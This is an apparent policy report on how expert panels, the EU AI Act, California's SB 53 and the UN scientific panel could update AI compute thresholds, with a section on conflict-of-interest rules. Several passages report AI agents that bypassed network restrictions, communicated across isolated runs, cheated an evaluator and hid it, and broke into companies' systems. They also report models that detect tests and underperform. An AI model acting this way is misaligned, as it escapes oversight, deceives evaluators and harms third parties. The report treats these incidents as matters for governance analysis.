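The panel has less power to obtain that data than to issue warnings. A request needs the backing of 20 members, a third of the panel, and the AI Office can refuse it as unnecessary or disproportionate. Only a rapporteur, a member the Commission appoints to lead a task, can make the request. The Commission pays members only for tasks the AI Office has asked for, so experts who prepare an alert on their own initiative work unpaid. Unless one of them is already a rapporteur, they may also have to rely on what the company has published.

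### The panel's first six months

The European Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026 (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The duties on general-purpose models had applied for ten months by then, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August.

The first serious incidents became public in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked an outside company and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three companies' systems during security tests. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both had told the Commission before the news became public, so the AI Office did not need an alert from the panel to learn of them. On 29 August the Office sent its first binding requests for information. One set, on safety and security, went to developers of some of the most advanced models,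 and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, the legal news service Mondaq reports.

On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, called a special meeting of the panel on the incidents. The agenda also covered self-improving AI systems and whether people can still monitor what models do (European Commission). The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office asked the companies for every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result.

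The requests may end in court. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market, not those still in testing. A Commission official answered that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office could do little in response to a panel alert about a dangerous unreleased model.

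The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists the panel's initial areas of work as evaluations; cyber risk; manipulation and socio-technical risks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and loss of control. The compute threshold is not on the list, although the Commission invited members to propose further topics and chose some members for their expertise in measuring compute.

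The Commission had announced no qualified alert by 25 November. The regulation requires publication of the panel's opinions, subject to confidentiality, but does not mention alerts by name, so the AI Office could conceivably have received and closed one without the public knowing. There has probably been none, because the panel is new and the AI Office was already investigating the companies that an alert would most obviously concern.

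### Moving the number: the delegated act

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to keep it in line with the state of the art. It does so by delegated act, which changes technical parts of a law without the full legislative process. The Commission drafts the change, consults experts whom the member states designate, and adopts it. Parliament and the Council of member governments then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three, as *Article 97 exercise of the delegation* notes. Parliament can block the act with a majority of all its members (361 of 720), and the Council can block it with a qualified majority. If neither objects, the new threshold becomes law.

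Under the European Commission's *Article 97*, the power lasts five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the extension. Without objections, the change therefore goes ahead, as it does under the anti-doping convention, but here the Commission makes the proposal rather than an expert agency.

The Act gives the scientific panel no set role in updating the compute threshold. Recital 111 asks the AI Office to engage with the scientific community, industry and civil society about the threshold, but it does not name the panel, and recitals guide interpretation without creating duties. Article 68 includes advice on classifying models with systemic risk among the panel's tasks, and members may start work on their own initiative. They could probably adopt an opinion that the threshold should be 10^26 FLOP, and the secretariat would have to publish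 it, but the Commission would not have to reply.

The panel's advisory role is very weak. The Montreal Protocol obliges governments to assess their controls every four years, whereas Article 51(3) sets no review date and lets the Commission judge when a review is necessary. In September 2026 the threshold was still 10^25, and the Commission appears to have announced no change since. The amendments to the Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 gave companies more time on high-risk AI systems but did not suspend the duties on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

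### Why a fixed number ages in two directions

Larger training runs and more efficient training both put pressure on a fixed threshold, and researchers have estimated both trends. Erben and colleagues estimate that the computation used to train frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a developer whose runs are a tenth the size of the leader's crosses any fixed threshold only 17 to 20 months after the leader, and one whose runs are a hundredth the size crosses it about three years after.

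GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was probably the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. By June 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI had counted more than 30. Forecasts are very uncertain. Erben and colleagues' projections of the total for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 models. Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models would cross that threshold in the coming months.

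Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation language models need to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. The table applies both trends to a threshold that equals the largest training run on the day lawmakers adopt it, with figures in multiples of 10^25 FLOP.

| Years after adoption | Largest training run | Computation that matches the original 10^25 model (range) |
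|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4–5 | 0.35 (0.19–0.55) |
| 2 | 16–25 | 0.13 (0.04–0.30) |
| 3 | 64–125 | 0.04 (0.007–0.17) |

After three years, a developer could match the original model with at most a sixth of the computation, and possibly less than a hundredth, and the Act's presumption would not apply to the new model. DeepSeek-V3 is a real example. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it in December 2024, five months after Llama 3.1 405B, and reported better results than Llama's on most standard tests. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula above, its training took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold and less than a tenth of what Llama used.

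The halving time is disputed. Ho's estimate implies that efficiency improved about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested well-known improvements from those years in small experiments and added others from the literature. Together these explained less than a hundredfold gain. They attributed most of the rest to the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, because the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. If they are right, no single halving time holds at every scale, and a regulator can't safely extrapolate one from small experiments. Full-scale experiments would settle more, but Erben and colleagues call them prohibitively expensive.

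A threshold meant to catch the few most advanced models has to rise four- to fivefold a year, while one meant to catch every model above a fixed level of ability has to fall, by nearly threefold a year on Ho's central estimate. Article 51(3) mentions both better algorithms, which are a reason to lower the threshold, and more efficient hardware, which is a reason to raise it, without choosing between them. The definition of high-impact capabilities favours raising it, because it compares a model with the most advanced ones. A model that was among the most advanced in 2023 can therefore drop out of the category without having become any less capable. But a model can also become dangerous in absolute terms while remaining well behind the leaders.

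### What the Joint Research Centre study proposed

Erben and colleagues chose the first purpose. They recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP so that the AI Office could concentrate on roughly the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also recommended reviewing the threshold every six months, based on how many models it covers, what recent models can do, and how much efficiency has improved. The threshold would have to allow for training compute doubling between reviews.

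The paper considers three ways to keep the threshold current. A dynamic threshold would follow the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its size. It would adjust automatically, but developers could not plan around it, it would miss gains in efficiency, and leading companies could influence it through what they disclose about their own runs. Fixed reviews are more predictable, though companies could time their training runs around them. The paper tentatively prefers the third option, continuous assessment by a permanent body with its own technical staff. This body could respond faster, but developers would get less warning of a change. The paper therefore suggests that regulators publish the range in which they expect future thresholds to fall.

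They argue for a higher threshold partly because the AI Office can examine only a limited number of models. This is a practical reason, but it is unrelated to how dangerous the models are, and a government that wanted weaker enforcement could create the same constraint by cutting the office's budget. A budget decision has already disturbed a scientific procedure at the tuna commission.

Their advice goes out of date quickly, too. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, a threshold of 10^26 adopted in mid-2025 would need replacing around the end of 2026. Growth may also be less steady than the trend suggests. In September 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because it had shifted effort from the first phase of training to later ones. Erben and colleagues had said that a version of this shift, in which companies improve existing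 models with little computation instead of training larger ones, would make compute thresholds ineffective altogether, but they had seen no sign of it. GPT-5 does not prove that this has happened, since later models may well have resumed the growth, but it weakens the case for pegging a threshold to the largest training run.

For efficient models that fall below the threshold, the paper favours using other parts of the Act over lowering the threshold, which would sweep in many old models that pose little risk. In practice, the Commission would designate these efficient models, with or without an alert from the panel. Raising the threshold would therefore make the panel more important. A model like DeepSeek-V3 would be 30 times below a threshold of 10^26, and somebody would have to notice that it deserved attention, perhaps without any data from the company.

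### Who wants the threshold raised

France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold in 2025 to ease the burden on their companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who often warns about the dangers of AI, also supported a revision, along with a mechanism for companies to rebut the presumption. Bengio now sits on the scientific panel. The two groups want the threshold changed for different reasons, and they could easily disagree about how far to move it or what should cover the models that no longer meet it.

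The Commission planned to brief member states on an update in September 2025. By April 2026 it had still not committed to one, although experts and governments had urged it to act.

No government or prominent expert appears to have campaigned publicly for keeping 10^25, but there are reasons to hesitate before raising it. Companies have built their compliance around the existing threshold, and frequent changes would make planning harder. A higher threshold would also remove the presumption from models that nobody has shown to be safe, while efficiency gains are making models below the threshold more capable. However, the current threshold applies the same presumption to a model from 2023 as to one trained with a hundred times the computation. The case for raising it would be stronger if the AI Office could show that it finds and designates capable models below the threshold, but it has not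 yet publicly designated one.

### California's annual review and the revoked US order

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, known as SB 53, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, including any used in later fine-tuning. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether and how to update the law's definitions. It must consult academics, industry, the open-source community and public bodies. It must also consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the criteria for coverage are, and whether outsiders can verify them. These considerations favour training compute over tests of a model's abilities, which give results only after training.

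The recommendations go to the state legislature, which must pass a new law to change anything. The heaviest duties under SB 53 fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This revenue limit exempts small companies from those duties without changing the compute threshold, and addresses much of the concern France and Germany raised in Europe.

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 went furthest in the other direction. It told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, after consulting other departments but without a vote in Congress. Until the Secretary defined them, companies had to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses.

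| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | US order of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Who proposes a change | European Commission | Department of Technology | Secretary of Commerce |
| Who decides | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | state legislature | Secretary of Commerce |
| When | "when necessary" | recommendations every year | regularly, as needed |
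| Formal role for an expert panel | none | none | none |

The American arrangement was the quickest to adjust and the easiest to abolish. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule that kept the 10^26 threshold, but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

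## The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI

The EU and California can update their thresholds only for companies covered by their own laws. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a wider reach. Its 40 experts come from all five UN regional groups, and its reports go to every government. But it does not qualify as even the weakest kind of trigger, because it is not allowed to recommend rules and no treaty links its findings to a next step.

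### What resolution 79/325 created

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, set up an advisory body on AI. In September 2024 that body proposed a scientific panel and a regular policy forum. Governments accepted both ideas the same month in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026). On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly settled the details by adopting resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote.

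The panel's members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Their task is to assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI by "synthesizing and analysing existing research". They must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, and they can add shorter thematic briefs. The panel may therefore tell governments that a safeguard often fails, but not that they should ban the models that depend on it. UNRIC's *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study* states that the panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy".

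The mandate also excludes military AI. The panel interprets this as excluding the misuse of chemical and biological technology where it concerns the military, so a treaty threshold aimed at weapons could fall partly outside the panel's remit.

Each year the panel presents its report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of up to two days for governments, companies and other groups. The Dialogue's co-chairs then write a summary. In 2027 they will also consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities, which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact at the General Assembly session that opens that September. Governments may decide at that review whether to continue the panel's terms of reference. None of these steps obliges governments to decide anything, whereas a recommendation from the Stockholm committee at least puts a listing on the conference's agenda.

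The resolution contains no rules of procedure. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments settled for a vague text because they could not agree on detailed principles. Developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The resolution does not include the advisory council that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggested as a compromise in May 2025. The council would have reviewed the panel's annual report to balance independence with political legitimacy.

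### The appointment vote

The Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported that Guterres chose 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates after three UN bodies reviewed them. The resolution required him to weigh expertise, geography and gender, and capped the number of members from any one country. The General Assembly voted on his list as a whole in February 2026, so a government that objected to one person had to take a position on all 40.

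The United States asked for a recorded vote. The General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The other 72 member states did not vote. The first members' terms run until 11 February 2029.

The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" and said the UN should not try to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. She said her government would not "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian states might influence, and she objected to the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members. The panel cannot regulate anything, so the first complaint fits its mandate poorly. The complaint about selection is stronger. The resolution required published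 criteria for the open call, but it did not require anyone to explain why the 40 successful candidates were chosen over more than 2,500 others.

Ukraine abstained, citing reported links between Russia's nominee and state institutions. Britain supported the panel but urged its members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion. In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel still had to settle how it secures and demonstrates its independence.

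### The preliminary report

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concluded that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

The tests are also becoming less reliable. Models may have memorised the answers to public tests, and they score almost perfectly on a growing number of tests, so those tests can no longer distinguish between strong models. Some models can detect tests and could deliberately underperform on them. The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, will follow their instructions.

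The panel says this creates an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence before they make rules, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. Experts working under the treaties on ozone and persistent chemicals faced a milder version, because they could spend years studying a substance whose properties did not change.

The panel was positive about some uses of AI. Software has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease that diabetes causes, and it saved patients' sight because clinics were already in place to treat them.

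The front matter describes the report as a "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. The report does not identify the disputed points or who disputed them. The ozone treaty's technical panel, by contrast, must reflect minority views in its reports. The UN panel is better at recording disagreement in the research than disagreement among its members. It notes, for example, that employment of young Americans in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect. It also lists seven areas in which it cannot draw confident conclusions, including how much AI helps non-state groups make biological weapons and whether existing governance measures work.

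The panel sometimes strayed from the non-prescriptive part of its mandate. It called a move from moderating content to regulating the systems that spread it "the most urgent governance shift required". It also described a UN platform as a "promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. These are mild suggestions, but a government that already suspects the UN of wanting to regulate AI will probably notice them.

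Panel members presented the report at the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. According to IISD, Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as the next priorities.

### The brief on the Hugging Face incident

In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The panel published a brief on the incident about two months later, on 21 September. That was fast for a scientific body. The climate panel takes six to seven years to complete a full assessment, and the ozone panels report every four years.

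According to the web page for *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests bypassed network restrictions between May and July and communicated across runs that were supposed to stay separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of two companies' systems, all without a human directing the individual steps.

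The panel distinguished mistakes an AI system makes because it lacks knowledge from behaviour that results from pursuing a goal that conflicts with its user's intentions. More capability usually reduces the mistakes, but better planning can make the second kind of behaviour worse, according to passages quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. The panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It made no recommendations and instead reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options.

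Publishing the brief quickly had drawbacks. The panel released it as an "advance unedited version", and Oweke notes that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), also included the quotable line "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which immediately appeared in headlines.

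On the same day, some members asked for calmer language. Joëlle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Yoshua Bengio, one of the two co-chairs, distinguished what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, and said experts still disagree about the extrapolations. A treaty would need the panel's reports to make that distinction for each finding.

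Also on 21 September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must remain under human control. Guterres pointed to a call for an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, he asked governments to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with "independent and credible oversight", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He also wanted comparable assessments and a common terminology, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

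The panel itself appears to have published nothing more by late November. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, in time for the second Dialogue in New York that May.

### Access and staff

The resolution gives the panel no right to test models or see company data, and companies have no duty to answer its questions. For the September brief, members relied on what OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed, an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR, and published research. If the companies had disclosed nothing, the panel would have had very little to assess.

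According to the panel's July report, the companies under evaluation largely design the safety tests themselves, and government experts mainly receive the results that developers choose to share. Confidence in a model's safety therefore depends largely on "developer goodwill". Some developers hold back models that exceed a risk threshold, but they set the threshold themselves and nobody outside the company verifies it. The EU's scientific panel can at least ask the AI Office to demand data.

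The resolution lets members consult outside experts informally, and Guterres has encouraged people from AI companies and safety institutes to engage. Oweke points out that four panel members have their main jobs at big American technology firms, but they presumably cannot share their employers' confidential data.

The panel also has modest support. The UN provides a secretariat "within existing resources", and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates it with staff from two other agencies. Beyond that, the panel depends on donations. Fudan University lists Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network, a private foundation, as donors to the first report. The secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the findings.

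### The climate panel's example

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the usual model for a global scientific body. Its member governments help define the questions, comment on drafts and approve each summary for policymakers line by line. Scientists write the text and keep responsibility for the evidence. The AI panel has no stage of government review and approval, which is a large part of why it could publish within months.

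Defenders of line-by-line approval argue that governments cannot easily disown a text they have approved, but the record is mixed. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at the UN climate conference in Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait prevented the conference from "welcoming" the same report. Line-by-line approval also lets reluctant governments delay or weaken the text, and Oweke reports that the sessions have grown harder as climate change has become more politicised.

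IPCC reports inform climate negotiations, but they do not change any country's obligations. Under the Paris Agreement, each government sets its own emissions target. The IPCC came closest to setting a legal number under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited the emissions of richer countries. The treaty needed weights to add up different gases, like those in the Montreal Protocol but based on warming. Article 5 adopted the weights that the IPCC had accepted and the parties had agreed on. If the parties revised them later, the new weights would apply only to targets adopted afterward.

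The arrangement worked for a narrow, technical number, and governments still had to confirm it. An AI treaty has a similar need because methods of estimating a model's training compute do not always give the same result. The UN panel could conceivably assess these methods without prescribing policy. Choosing the compute limit is different because it depends on how much risk governments will accept and how many models they can supervise.

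### Could the panel anchor treaty revisions?

The UN panel can take only the first of the four steps that lead from a finding to a binding rule. A treaty could supply some of the missing steps, but its parties could not by themselves change the General Assembly resolution that created the panel.

| What the panel lacks | Position now | Could a treaty clause supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| A treaty that refers to it | none does | yes, as the anti-doping convention refers to an outside agency |
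| A mandate to recommend | findings must be non-prescriptive | no, but the treaty could give this task to another body |
| Access to models and data | voluntary disclosure only | yes, for companies that the parties can regulate |
| Staff and money | existing UN resources and donations | money, yes; a change in the secretariat needs the UN's agreement |
| A secure future | governments may revisit its terms in 2027–28 | no |
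| Authority over military AI | excluded | no |

The panel has said it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States", so the Assembly could widen its mandate. The February vote suggests that a majority would support this. But a panel that recommended thresholds would be much closer to what the United States accused it of being, and American companies build many of the models that a treaty would need to cover.

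The same problem limits a clause on access. By the panel's count, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35 and those in the rest of the world 13. If neither the United States nor China joined, the parties would be home to the developers of at most 13 of the 107 models. They could still require disclosure from companies that want to sell in their markets, as the EU does, but that gives them little power over a model that a company keeps for internal use. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were in training and testing at the time.

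Timing is a smaller obstacle. Training compute grows so fast that a limit could be badly out of date by the time the next annual report appears, though thematic briefs could fill the gap. The panel's finding that tests are becoming unreliable is more serious. If a rule took effect when models reached a certain level of ability, somebody would have to certify that level, and the panel considers the methods for doing so underdeveloped.

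### One panel or two

Many of these gaps would disappear if a treaty created its own technical body. The parties could give it a mandate to make recommendations, full-time staff and the legal means to handle confidential data. It could also be more specialised than the UN panel, which covers subjects from farming to child safety. A body in charge of a compute limit, for example, would mainly need people who can estimate the compute used in training runs and evaluate models. The United States could join such a treaty without accepting the UN panel, and the General Assembly could not abolish the treaty's body in a review.

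A separate body would also shield the panel from outside pressure. Companies and governments have a reason to influence experts whose findings can change what they must do. Governments that want ketamine controlled already lobby WHO for this reason. The UN panel's reports would be less useful if members had to write each sentence with its legal effect in mind.

The argument for a single panel is that it gives governments a shared evidence base, which a second body could split. According to Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, the panel's co-chairs describe their report as a common baseline for all governments, including those of countries that develop no AI. Parson's account of how a single assessment helped end the deadlock in the ozone talks supports this view. Separate expert bodies can also disagree about the same facts, as WHO's committee and its African counterpart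 did over mpox in September 2025.

Fairness is another argument for a broad panel. According to UN figures cited in the panel's report, 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in major discussions on AI governance. A small technical body would probably draw its members from countries that already have AI experts. The UN panel has members from Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde and Saint Kitts and Nevis.

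The ozone treaty avoids this choice by having separate science and technology panels that answer to the same parties. An AI treaty could divide the work similarly, with the UN panel assessing capabilities and risks for all governments and a treaty body proposing the numbers. This seems the better arrangement, mainly because the UN panel could start its assessments now, without new powers. The two bodies would sometimes disagree, and governments would be tempted to cite whichever suited them. The treaty could reduce that temptation by requiring its own body to start from the panel's latest findings and explain in writing any that it rejected.

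## Conflict-of-interest rules for panel experts

A treaty body that proposed compute limits for AI would need people who can estimate the size of a training run and test what a model can do, and many of them work for the companies that train the models. The parties to the ozone treaty faced the same problem in 1989, when most of the engineers who knew how to replace CFCs worked for companies that made or used them. The parties let those engineers onto the panel and wrote rules to manage their conflicts of interest. The EU, by contrast, bars people who work for AI developers from its scientific panel.

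### What industry experts know, and what they may overlook

Engineers learn things that never reach a journal, such as which substitute damages a compressor or how long a factory takes to convert. Adam Chattaway, who co-chairs the ozone panel's fire suppression committee, is a retired aerospace engineer with more than 36 years of research on replacements for halons, the ozone-depleting gases in many fire extinguishers. Few academics could have acquired that experience. As Parson argues, industry members could also help make their own forecasts come true.

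The argument against industry experts is that their companies have an interest in which solution is chosen. In the early 1990s chemical makers were promoting HFCs, which they could patent, as the replacement for CFCs in refrigerators. In 1992 Greenpeace and a struggling East German manufacturer built a refrigerator that ran on hydrocarbons, which are cheap and which nobody could patent. Established manufacturers had warned that these gases were flammable, but within a few years most German companies were using them. This doesn't prove that the ozone committees were biased, but it suggests that industry experts are more reliable on whether a known substitute works than on whether a better one exists that none of their employers sells.

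Conflicting interests on the ozone panel partly cancelled out, because refrigerator makers wanted cheap substitutes and chemical makers wanted expensive ones. AI developers also compete, but they share an interest in rules that don't restrict their own models.

### Decision XXIV/8

The parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted the technology panel's current rules in 2012, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/8*. The rules define a conflict of interest as a current interest of a member, or of the member's partner or dependant, that, "in the opinion of a reasonable person", significantly impairs the member's objectivity or gives somebody an unfair advantage, or appears to do either.

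Members must declare their interests every year and report any important change within 30 days. They list jobs, consultancies, shares, patents, research grants and advice to governments, as well as who pays for their work on the panel. They may withhold some information, for example to protect commercial secrets, but must say so and stay out of all discussion of related topics. Under this rule, an AI company's employee who had signed a confidentiality agreement would probably have to stay out of discussions on the subjects where a panel most wanted help.

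Critics often object to members on two grounds that the rules do not count as conflicts of interest. The first is strong opinions, which are allowed because the parties want members with different perspectives. The second is past interests that can no longer affect a member's judgement, or possible future ones. For example, a member who has applied for a job at a chemical company has a conflict, but one who merely hopes to work there does not.

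Disputes go through several stages.

1. The member and the co-chairs try to settle the matter between them. They can consult an advisory body made up of three officers of the treaty's meetings, whose advice is confidential.
2. If they cannot agree, the panel can ask the secretariat to find an outside mediator.
3. As a last resort, the other members vote. They need a three-quarters majority to make a panel member withdraw from an area of work. For most members of the specialist committees, the committee's co-chairs decide, and the member can appeal to the panel.

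Withdrawal may bar a member from both discussing and deciding a topic, or only from deciding it. In either case, the member can still answer questions if colleagues ask. The panel can also dismiss a member by a two-thirds vote, subject to appeal to the meeting of the parties. With 21 members, dismissing someone takes 14 votes, but forcing that person to withdraw from a single topic takes 15 of the other 20. The drafters are unlikely to have intended dismissal to require fewer votes than withdrawal.

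### One member's declaration

The secretariat publishes the members' forms in full. In the Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Members*, Ashley Woodcock, a British professor of respiratory medicine who co-chairs the panel, declares that he is non-executive chairman of a unit that runs clinical trials. Some of its trials test inhaled medicines with less effect on the climate, and inhalers are among the products the panel's medical committee assesses. A charity owns the unit and receives its surpluses, and Woodcock states that he has no involvement in the commercial side of the trials. The unit has helped pay for his travel and leave for panel work. He also lists a 2014 speaking fee from GlaxoSmithKline, a drug company, which the rules probably did not require him to declare.

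This tie could lead somebody to question his position, since a faster switch to new inhalers could bring the unit more work. It is also part of what makes him useful. The form gives no sums of money and does not record whether he or anyone else thought he should withdraw from a topic. Outsiders can therefore see the members' ties but usually not what the panel did about them.

No one seems to check the forms very closely either. One member's form still contains the template's instruction to describe his activity. The Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Replenishment Task Force (Decision XXXVII/6) Members* covers the task force that estimated the Multilateral Fund's needs for 2027–2029. It includes one co-chair's form that expired at the end of 2025, alongside forms her colleagues signed in January 2026.

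The same page shows that conflicts can also come from ties to UN agencies and governments. One member of the task force prepares project documents for the UN agencies that spend the fund's money, and another lists some of those agencies among his consulting clients, along with manufacturers. A larger fund could mean more work for both. Donors could use this to challenge the task force's estimate, although people who have prepared such projects are also most likely to know what they cost. The rules treat government ties even more lightly. They bar current representatives of governments, but one co-chair is a full-time employee of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which implements the Protocol in the United States and pays for her participation.

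### The 2009 influenza committee

WHO's first emergency committee met in April 2009, after a new strain of H1N1 influenza appeared in Mexico and the United States. WHO published the chair's name but kept the other members' names secret to protect them from outside pressure. Their advice mattered to drug companies because several governments had signed contracts for pandemic vaccine that took effect once WHO declared a pandemic, which it did on 11 June 2009. The pandemic proved milder than many had feared, and governments were left with large stocks of unused vaccine.

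In June 2010 Deborah Cohen of the BMJ, a medical journal, and Philip Carter of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that some experts who helped prepare WHO's 2004 pandemic guidance on vaccines and antiviral drugs had done paid work for Roche and GlaxoSmithKline, which made the main antivirals. The guidance encouraged governments to consider stockpiling such drugs. The experts had declared the payments in other publications, but WHO did not mention them in the guidance. People outside WHO could not check the emergency committee for similar ties while its membership was secret.

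Margaret Chan, then Director-General, denied that commercial interests had influenced her decisions. In August 2010, when the emergency ended, WHO published the members' names and the interests some of them had declared.

A review committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, reported in May 2011 that it had found "no evidence of malfeasance" and that no critic had produced direct evidence of commercial influence on WHO's decisions. But it criticised WHO for keeping members' names secret for so long and for lacking sufficiently open procedures on conflicts of interest. It recommended that WHO disclose members' backgrounds and relationships when appointing them.

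Critics could fairly object that Chan had appointed the review committee and that biased judgement seldom leaves documents behind, but the same objections would apply to almost any inquiry into a closed meeting. The secrecy was meant to protect the experts, but it did at least as much damage as the payments because it left WHO unable to answer the accusation against them until the emergency was over.

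### Who declares, and who can read it

WHO now publishes the names of its emergency committee members and asks them to declare their interests before they meet. Its staff review the forms and can exclude a member from all or part of a meeting. The Stockholm committee had a conflict procedure before the ozone panel adopted its present one, and Decision XXIV/8 mentions the Stockholm procedure as a precedent. Governments send the Stockholm secretariat a declaration of interests with each nominee. Many nominees work for the ministries or regulators that would have to carry out a ban, so a form about commercial ties misses much of what might influence them.

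The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) sets out a more demanding declaration form for the EU's AI panel than the ozone panel's. The form covers jobs, consultancies, seats on advisory boards, research support and expert testimony from the past five years, as well as current investments, patents and the interests of spouses, children and parents. A declared interest does not by itself disqualify a candidate. The Commission decides whether there is a conflict, and can then reject the candidate or appoint them with restrictions, such as staying out of certain drafting or votes. It publishes members' declarations but asks search engines not to list them.

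| Body | Whose interests count | What the public can see | Possible sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone technology panel | members, partners and dependants; current interests | each member's full declaration | withdrawal from a topic; dismissal |
| Stockholm committee | members | members' names | the conference can refuse an appointment |
| WHO emergency committees | members, their spouses or partners, and children | names; meeting reports may note conflicts | exclusion from all or part of a meeting |
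| EU AI panel | members and close family; mostly the past five years | declarations and CVs | rejection, partial exclusion or dismissal |
| UN AI panel | members | names and the panel's donors; no declarations in its first report | no published procedure |

### The EU panel's bar on ties to developers

The EU panel is the only one of the five with a general ban on working for the companies concerned. Under the implementing regulation, members may not be employed by an AI provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, during their two-year term. The call for candidates omits the independence condition. Read literally, it would exclude anyone with a contract with a provider, even a paid chatbot subscription, so the Commission must be applying a narrower test.

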